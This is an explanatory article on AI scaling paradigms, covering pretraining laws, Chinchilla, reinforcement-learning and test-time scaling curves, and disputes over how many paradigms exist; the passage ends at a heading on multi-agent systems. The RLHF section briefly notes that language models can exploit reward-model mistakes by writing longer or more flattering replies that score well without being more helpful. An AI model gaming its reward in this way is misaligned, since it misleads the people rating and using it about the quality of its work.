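# Forecasting new scaling paradigms in AI and the predictability of research breakthroughs

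## What is a scaling paradigm?

A scaling paradigm is a way of training or using an AI model that keeps producing better results as developers increase computing power by several orders of magnitude. The standard example is training a language model on a very large body of text, which accounted for most of the gains in such models until about 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI presented another paradigm with o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. AI forecasters want to know whether and when a further paradigm will arrive, because it could make projections based on the existing ones wrong.

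### How developers build a language model

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Its *training data* is text split into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 20 million web documents containing about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens.

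*Compute* means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

In pretraining, which comes first, the model reads text and assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Jason Wei's *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of lecture slides from his time at OpenAI, lists some of the many things a model must learn to predict tokens well. It needs some geography to finish the sentence "The capital of Azerbaijan is" and some arithmetic to finish an answer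 key that reads "3 + 8 + 4 =". The usual measure of error is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives "Baku" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

After pretraining, a model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers that people prefer. For example, the model writes two replies to a question about a sore knee, a person picks the clearer one, and training makes similar replies more likely.

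Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. For example, one problem in Wei's slides is to find the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8. A program can compare the model's last line with the correct answer, 1,771,561, using very little computation. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that end with the correct answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. He wrote that training on mathematics and code puzzles led models to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how.

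Finally, the model uses compute to answer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model that must answer Wei's problem in a single token has to do the whole calculation at once. If it can write out steps first, it can write 22, then 10,648, then 1,331, and then square the last number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

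Compute spent at this stage is called *test-time compute*. One use of it is longer reasoning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes generating several answers and ranking them, searching over partial solutions, and checking results.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to measurements. They train a family of similar models with different amounts of compute, plot the loss of each, and look for a formula that passes through the points. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write the usual formula for compute as

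L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and K and γ are fitted constants. The exponent γ sets how quickly the loss falls toward its floor, E, as compute grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call E the irreducible loss and the remainder, K × C^(−γ), the reducible loss. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. One of Wei's examples begins "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to", and could continue with "drink" or "study", so even a perfect model would have to divide its probability between them.

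Suppose the exponent is 0.05. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A hundredfold increase reduces it by about 21%. Halving it requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues stressed that the trend was smooth and held over more than six orders of magnitude, which made it possible to calculate the return on a larger training run in advance. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* concludes from the same graphs that scaling is inefficient, because the exponents are so small that each further gain requires many times more compute than the one before. Both descriptions of the curve are correct, but the curve doesn't show how much a small drop in loss is worth. When Henighan and colleagues adapted image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with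 model size even where the loss on generating images was already close to its minimum.

The figure of 0.05 is best treated as an illustration. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.050 for language, but they fitted their curve without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, but only about a thousand times with an exponent of 0.10. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for language, even with data from the largest models at the time.

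*From Approximation to Emergence* describes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, not universal physical laws. If developers change the data or the training method, they have to measure the constants again. The loss is also an average over a huge number of small skills that do not improve together, so a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting a sudden jump in one skill. Wei gives the example of three OpenAI models of increasing size that were told to translate a sentence into Spanish. The two smaller models, ada and babbage, repeated the English, while the largest, curie, translated it.

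### Law, scaling, paradigm and breakthrough

Arguments about whether "scaling is over" often go wrong because the parties mean different things by it. A *scaling law* is a measured relation, while *scaling* is the act of spending more compute. If every company stopped enlarging its training runs, scaling would stop but the law would still hold. Evidence that the law still holds therefore doesn't show that companies are still scaling, or that customers would pay for the models that further scaling would produce.

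A *scaling paradigm* is a method that keeps improving as it is given more of some input, such as compute. Wei defines scaling as a situation in which you "move along a continuous axis and expect sustained improvement", and the paradigm provides that axis. He contrasts this with deep learning between about 2010 and 2017, when researchers would try to improve results on a benchmark such as ImageNet, a collection of images, by adding a better architecture, then a better optimiser, then careful tuning. Each gain needed a new idea. A method that improves with twice the compute and then stalls is not a scaling paradigm, even if it is useful.

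A *breakthrough* is a single research result that makes a new method work. It may or may not open a paradigm, and the history of chain-of-thought reasoning has examples of both. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that a language model solves harder problems if the prompt leads it to write out intermediate steps. This was a breakthrough, but prompting alone gave developers little to use more training compute on. Wei adds that prompting is also limited because most reasoning on the internet is a tidy write-up, without the false starts and corrections of someone actually thinking. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce that kind of thinking itself. Developers could then improve results either by using more compute for this training or by letting the model reason for longer.

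Usage in the field is looser than this. *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an article by Briski for the chip maker NVIDIA, describes three distinct "laws", for pretraining, post-training (any training after pretraining) and test-time compute. These are closer to paradigms than to laws, and it is doubtful that post-training, as the article describes it, is even a paradigm. It includes pruning and quantization, which make a model cheaper to run. The main figure given for it, that post-training could take around 30 times the compute of pretraining, is a total across the many derivative models that different organisations might build from one original. That figure is a forecast of demand for chips, which NVIDIA sells, and does not describe how any one model improves with more compute.

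Researchers also divide scaling paradigms differently. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) sorts them into training-time and test-time, and places its own reinforcement-learning method in the training-time group with ordinary pretraining. Wei also counts two, but his are next-word prediction and reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In his division, o1 belongs to the second paradigm both when it trains and when it answers. The number of paradigms so far depends on which division one uses.

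These terms help clarify statements that otherwise sound like announcements of a dead end. In an interview reported by The Decoder (2025), Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of a rival company, said that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to research. He claimed that something important is still missing and that a breakthrough will have to supply it. He also expected current methods to keep improving with scale, so he was not disputing the scaling laws or the paradigms in use.

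### Why forecasters care

Most forecasts of AI extend a trend, and most trends come from models that developers built in similar ways. For example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do on three tests in January 2026. These agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line.

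They first fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the score on each test. Before using this method, they tried it and five alternatives on 38 existing models by fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. For the best models of each period, the method's typical error was just under ten percentage points, the second lowest of the six.

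The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, was 54% with a simple setup around the model and 87% with the best setups available. For Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and where 1 is the level of a human expert, was 0.73.

Nearly all the models used in these fits came from the period when pretraining drove the gains. Pimpale and colleagues wrote that o1 might mark the start of a new "inference scaling" paradigm, which "might invalidate our predictions". They saw this as a reason to expect faster progress than they had projected.

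Their checks could not remove this worry because some of the test windows were as short as two months and almost all the data lay within one paradigm. A good result therefore showed only that the method worked while the paradigm lasted. The error bars have the same limitation. Their estimated date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They computed such intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which accounts for the scatter around the old trend but not for the chance that the trend itself changes.

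A new paradigm can also make a forecaster track the wrong quantity. Where Pimpale and colleagues used compute as an input, they counted only pretraining compute. According to Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, RLVR in 2025 took up compute that the laboratories had meant for pretraining. He also says that models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement-learning runs grew much longer. A forecaster who judged that year's progress by pretraining compute would have missed much of its cause.

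A projection of the old gains can also be too high, if the paradigm runs out and nothing replaces it. Or the trend may continue through a change of paradigm. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that new paradigms have let scaling continue once an older method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. On that view, a straight line through past progress already reflects paradigm changes, and a forecaster can extend it without knowing what the next paradigm will be.

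Much of the debate depends on two claims. One is that another paradigm is likely soon. Alexander gives a 25% chance that one as large as language models, or as deep learning itself, will arrive within three to five years, and he thinks the true pace will be faster. A 25% chance is not "likely", and the claim is easier to defend for smaller steps the size of o1. He is more guarded in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he says that researchers keep inventing ways around data shortages and that forecasters do not know how long this will continue.

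The other claim is that the overall rate of discoveries may be steady enough to project, even though nobody can name next year's discoveries. Alexander relies on a version of this claim when he writes that fields tend to gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If the claim holds for scaling paradigms, forecasters could estimate the probability of another one without knowing what it will be. But totals and averages are steady when they cover many separate events, and there have been only a handful of scaling paradigms by any of the counts above.

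## What does each known scaling paradigm gain from more compute?

Researchers have published scaling curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning. They measure pretraining in loss and the other two in the share of problems a model solves. Comparing all three requires converting between these units, and the conversions are much less reliable than the curves.

### Pretraining

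Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each input. When text was plentiful, the loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.076, so doubling the size of the model multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When text was scarce, the loss scaled as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. They saw no bend in the curve up to their largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, though they noted it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

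A developer also has to decide how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, because doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

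Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that such models were too large for the amount of text they had read. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to both inputs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. The second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little training text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a developer who adds nothing else soon gains very little.

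The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were inaccurate because their fitting program stopped too early and they rounded one exponent too coarsely. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

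To test their claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, the improvement comes from the extra text. Gopher's loss is about 0.18 above the floor, with 0.05 due to too few parameters and 0.13 due to too little text, while Chinchilla's is about 0.16 above the floor, split almost evenly between the two. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which was more than seven points better than Gopher.

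Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because of how they set the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower the rate over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. Short runs therefore ended before the rate had come down, which made training on less text look worse than it was. The researchers also relied mostly on very small models.

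If a developer splits the compute budget optimally between model size and training data, the corrected constants imply that reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times the compute, compared with about a million times under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05. Even with the more favorable exponent, 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its calculated loss only from 1.97 to about 1.89, because 1.82 of that loss is irreducible.

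The formula is also less reliable far from the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that fits to their smallest and largest models gave different projections, but they did not model this curvature. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the same set of runs. The formula fit the whole set well, but when fitted only to runs that used less compute, it poorly predicted runs that used up to 50 times more. The errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

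Developers in 2026 no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer then costs less to generate.

Companies have also given post-training a larger share of their compute. Nathan Lambert's talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Pretraining falls from 67% of their compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to a projected 55%. Because these figures are shares, pretraining would still use about as much compute as before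 if the two companies' total compute grew about tenfold over the period. The estimates therefore show where the companies expect the best return on extra compute, but they are not evidence that the pretraining scaling law has broken.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes on letting the model attempt problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 80 GPUs for a run, of which 64 generated attempts and 16 updated the model. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 mathematics problems that it had not trained on, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted an S-curve to this pass rate:

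R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For a model with eight billion parameters, they estimated a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.7. A run that has reached C_mid has made half of its total gain. With this B, twice that compute brings it to 76%, and ten times that compute to 98%. The next tenfold increase adds less than two percentage points. Under a power law like the one for pretraining, gains would continue for much longer.

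Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65. When they dropped the earliest points, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

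This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the test only doubled the compute, and a forecaster usually wants to know about the next factor of 100. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate this kind of training over a limited range. The reliability of its predictions of later performance from earlier performance depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A developer in the steep middle of an S-curve may be unable to tell how far away the plateau is.

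The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer chains of reasoning also raised it, although they slowed the early gains. A larger model outperformed the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. But once the researchers combined their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling, so developers can't expect each new fix to raise it by another nine points.

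A higher pass rate after training can mean that a model solves problems more consistently or that it can solve more of them. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the original, so training had mainly made it more consistent. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the original model rarely got right, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

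### How much reinforcement learning costs compared with longer reasoning

OpenAI released the first public scaling curves for reasoning models with o1. Two charts plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. The compute axes were logarithmic, and the points in both charts lay close to a straight line. OpenAI at first left the numbers off these axes, but a later version gave relative values, and each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute.

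Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares o1's gains from test-time compute and reinforcement-learning compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was about half as large for reinforcement learning, so on this reading, matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

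He checked this against a chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, in which accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. He also compared o3 with o1. By his account, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning, and it matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits the same rule, since ten is about three squared.

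The rule is rough. If a hundredfold increase in compute raises performance from 33% to 66%, going from 20% to 80% at the same rate would take about 4,000 times the compute. The o3 chart implies about 7,000 times. All of these curves come from OpenAI, and the training curves come from one kind of test. Other companies have not published such curves, so Ord infers that they do no better from the fact that their models are about as good as OpenAI's.

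*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes reinforcement learning's poor scaling to how little information the model gets from each token it generates. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 possibilities takes about 16 bits of information, and even once a model can guess most of the text, each new token still teaches it about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model must write a whole chain of reasoning to get at most one bit, and it gets the full bit only if its chance of success was 50%.

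If the chain is 10,000 tokens long, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it receives about three million times less. Ord summarises the range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and a bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a forum post. To explain the shallower slope, reinforcement learning's disadvantage would also have to grow during training, because a constant 30,000-fold difference in efficiency would only shift its curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. That growth could happen, because developers move on to longer tasks as models improve, but the o1 charts do not show whether it did.

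Ord suspects that the main effect of the shortage of information will be narrower skills. Results from Cheng and colleagues give this some support. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

### The price of a GPT-sized step

Ord then asks how much more compute reinforcement learning would need to match one step in OpenAI's early series of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. He uses two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, so it would need six instead of three, or a millionfold increase.

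So one GPT-sized step takes about 100 times more compute in pretraining, 1,000 times more at test time or 1,000,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Ord calls this an educated guess. The order of the three is more believable than the numbers, because one of the two estimates comes from a study of board games and the last step of the calculation multiplies any error in the slopes. A literal reading of the o1 chart lowers the figure for reinforcement learning to about 300,000.

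The comparison also assumes that a developer could get the same result by training a new model or by giving the old one more thinking time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any expense. Where that is true, more thinking time cannot replace training, and an exchange rate between the two is meaningless. Ord's figures work best where both models can solve some of the problems.

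Developers can also get more improvement from the same amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that the slope and the ceiling both depend on the training recipe, and Ord's measurements cover OpenAI's recipes from 2024 and 2025. Rewarding partial success would give the model more than one bit of information per attempt, although Ord doubts that it would provide more than a few useful bits. Lambert reports that developers now rely heavily on language models to grade tasks that have no automatic check. This lets models train on more kinds of tasks, but the grading also uses compute.

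Finally, developers can train models on the long answers they used compute to generate. In one stage of training R1, an early open reasoning model, DeepSeek sampled many answers, kept the good ones and trained the model on them. A company that does this runs the search once, and later models can produce similar answers with less searching. Ord's estimates leave out this effect because they treat training and test-time compute as separate.

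### Test-time compute

On the o1 chart, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in test-time compute. Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on another AIME test, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that for some combinations of model and test, accuracy levels off below 80% or climbs more slowly. The straight-line trend must also end eventually, since no model can score above 100%.

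Ord thinks much of the benefit of reinforcement learning has come through this curve. He compared Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which it was probably trained from. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.6 was only slightly worse. Most of Sonnet 3.7's lead came from its ability to make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer. The company has to pay for these longer chains every time someone asks a question, not just once as with training.

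Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the bill for running AI models might rise. Models may use more compute to do the same work, or they may take on larger tasks. Suppose a model spends $5 on a job that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $50 on a job that a person would do for $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what a person would charge. The model would risk becoming uneconomic only if that percentage rose, and the total bill doesn't show whether it has.

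In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026) says that how far a model can improve by thinking for longer depends on whether it can use more compute on a task than it ever used on one in training. Suppose a model was trained with chains of reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens. In one kind of scaling, it improves as it thinks for longer, but only up to 100,000 tokens. In the other, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*, it keeps improving at a million tokens and perhaps at a billion.

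A single enormous training task could blur the distinction, so he sets the boundary at N, the compute per task for which tasks at or below that level used 99% of all training compute. He describes a model by two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The *slope* is the ratio of the gains beyond N to the gains expected from extending the earlier curve. If a model gained 30 points for each tenfold increase up to N, and gains 15 points between N and 10N, its slope is 0.5.

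Tillman considers the evidence "pretty good" that o1 and R1 were of the limited kind. He thinks AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. But outsiders do not know how much compute companies spend per task in training, so they cannot place N on a public curve. If a model keeps improving at a million tokens, it may be extrapolating, or it may have trained on tasks of that length.

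The second possibility is plausible because training tasks have become very long. Lambert shows figures from a day of reinforcement learning at Microsoft AI, which he does not count among the leading developers. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes. The median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, where in each turn the model acts and then sees the result.

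Longer training tasks raise N, so even a model that can't extrapolate can use more thinking. They also make Ord's information problem worse, since the model waits longer for each reward. Extrapolation would let a developer partly avoid this problem by training the model on shorter tasks and running it on longer ones. If Tillman is right that extrapolation is new and improving, the test-time curve could continue well past the point where o1's would have stopped.

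### Growth from a low base

Despite its shallow slope, reinforcement learning at first improved models with little added total compute, because developers had been using so little for it. Ord illustrates this with a model whose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of its pretraining compute. The table extends his calculation over four tenfold increases, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
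|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each row brings the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to total training compute and the last multiplies it by nine. If accuracy follows an S-curve like Khatri and colleagues', the later rows may also bring smaller improvements.

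In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That November, Ord estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold across the industry while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected another factor of 10 or 100 to bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability", after which growth would no longer be cheap. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, so a further millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the original size.

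SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest that developers have since used up much of that room. In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about 13 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. By late 2026, they were expected to spend about eight times as much on post-training as on pretraining. They can't repeat that hundredfold change in the ratio, because only 7% of their compute is left in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can now grow only about as fast as the companies' total compute, unless they take chips away from serving customers or from other research.

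Pretraining compute grew about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, starting from budgets that were tiny by today's standards. OpenAI then scaled it up by roughly another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it soon withdrew. Test-time compute also becomes harder to scale as spending rises. Making an answer 30 times longer is much easier to afford when the original costs a cent than when it costs $100.

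This is why forecasters care so much about the next paradigm. A new method would probably start with a small budget, so developers could increase its compute a thousandfold before their total costs rose much. Without a new method, they have to spend nearly ten times as much for each further tenfold increase in compute, or find recipes that get more out of the compute they already have.

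## How many scaling paradigms have there been?

Published counts run from two to six, partly because they cover different stretches of history. Jason Wei and NVIDIA count only methods for building and running large language models. The AI researcher Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, starts in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition. Scott Alexander goes back to the 1950s. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever divides the years since 2012 into ages instead of listing methods.

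NVIDIA's count has also grown. Briski described three scaling laws in early 2025. By March 2026 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counted four when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

| Author | Date | Items | What separates one item from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | About late 2024 | Next-word prediction (from 2018); reinforcement learning on chains of thought (2024) | A new axis along which more compute brings steady improvement |
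| Morris, in Freethink | About April 2025 | Deep neural networks (2012); transformer language models (2017); RLHF (2022); reasoning (2024) | A new source of data: labelled images, web text, human ratings, automatic checkers |
| Briski, for NVIDIA | Early 2025 | Pretraining; post-training; test-time scaling | The stage at which someone spends the compute |
| Huang, to Fridman | March 2026 | The same three, plus agentic scaling | The same, with many agents running at once |
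| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Neural networks (1950s); multi-layer perceptron (1967); modern deep learning (2010); transformers and language models (2017); RLHF and chatbots (2022); chain of thought and test-time compute (2024) | A landmark discovery on the way to current models |
| Sutskever, to Patel | November 2025 | Age of research (2012–2020); age of scaling (2020–2025); research again | Whether researchers mostly try new ideas or enlarge a known recipe |

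Everyone who lists methods includes pretrained language models and some form of reasoning. They disagree about whether to include RLHF and agents, and about how far back to go.

Sutskever comes close to counting only one scaling paradigm. He told Patel that pretraining was a particular recipe, and that companies loved it because it was a low-risk way to invest. He first described the shift to reinforcement learning as a move from one type of scaling to another, but then said "I wouldn't even call it scaling". He thinks developers should ask whether they could use the compute more productively, because the model learns so little from each long attempt during reinforcement learning.

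NVIDIA has the opposite incentive, since every additional law gives customers another reason to buy its chips. Briski says that reasoning models will drive further demand for accelerated computing. In 2026, NVIDIA used a history of four scaling laws to introduce a new processor, the Vera CPU. The fourth law in that history was "agentic AI and reinforcement learning", whereas Briski had put reinforcement learning under the second law and Huang's fourth law was about agents that create more agents. Huang also says that intelligence will scale with compute alone, which would make all four laws different ways of using compute.

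### What the lists count

Wei counts each new axis of compute as a paradigm, and this test comes closest to the definition of a scaling paradigm. It gives two paradigms if reinforcement learning and longer thinking are grouped together, as Wei does, and three if they are separate. Meta tracked them separately, alongside pretraining, when it released its model Muse Spark in April 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim that its reinforcement learning now gives "smooth, predictable gains". Three is the more useful count for forecasting, because a developer can increase either kind of compute without the other and OpenAI's charts for o1 show different slopes for the two.

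Morris counts paradigms by new sources of data and finds four since 2012. A stricter definition could count only new training objectives, meaning changes in what the training procedure tries to achieve. Morris notes that his list contains only two broad kinds of objective. Image classifiers and pretrained language models use supervised learning, in which the model learns to match a given answer. RLHF and reasoning models use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score.

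An even stricter test counts only new architectures, meaning new arrangements of the calculations inside the network. By that test, there has been no new paradigm since the transformer in 2017, because the leading reasoning models are still transformers.

Others divide the period by product release. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) place breaks in the years since 2017 at GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022, which they include because of its mass adoption, and o1 in September 2024. They propose to detect breaks by measuring how quickly usage spreads across different models, but have not yet fitted this measure to data. One of their examples is the January 2025 release by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which upset assumptions about cost. A large price cut could therefore count as a break on their measure even if nobody had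 found a new way to turn compute into capability.

Alexander uses several of these tests at once. The multi-layer perceptron is an architecture, while his entry for 2022 pairs a training method with a product. He also offers a way to rank the entries by size, which the other lists lack. He pictures AI systems as an evolutionary tree, in which a change that branches off nearer the root is bigger. Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent common ancestor with other chatbots and a very distant one with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron. The number of paradigms therefore depends on how deep in the tree you count, and anyone who predicts a new paradigm should say whether it would be as big as deep learning or as big as o1.

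### RLHF: a paradigm or a finishing step?

RLHF clearly passes three of the tests. People's ratings of replies were a new source of data, the model was trained to get a high score instead of to predict the next word, and the result was a product that millions of people used. It clearly fails the architecture test, because it adjusts the parameters of an existing model.

The dispute over RLHF is about how much it benefits from more compute. Wei leaves it off his list of scaling paradigms, and Briski classes it as post-training, alongside fine-tuning and distillation. SemiAnalysis estimates that all post-training used only 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute more than a year after ChatGPT came out, which also suggests that RLHF was a finishing step. If RLHF had gained as much as pretraining from each tenfold increase in compute, the two companies would have had a strong reason to use more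 compute for it.

There is also a practical reason to expect RLHF to stop improving early. People can rate only so many replies, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate the raters and score far more replies than they could. But the reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model can learn to exploit them, for example by writing longer or more flattering replies that score well without being more helpful. A program that checks whether a numerical answer is correct is much harder to exploit.

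RLHF was a breakthrough with enormous commercial effects, but nobody has shown that it is a scaling paradigm by the compute test. Neither Morris nor Alexander offers a curve showing that training on human preferences improves with 100 times more compute. NVIDIA wrote in July 2026 that post-training is "no longer a one-time finishing step", because the tools and situations that agents face keep changing. That may be true of post-training as a whole, but it does not show that training on human preferences improves with that much more compute.

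### Multi-agent systems: a new axis or more test-time compute?

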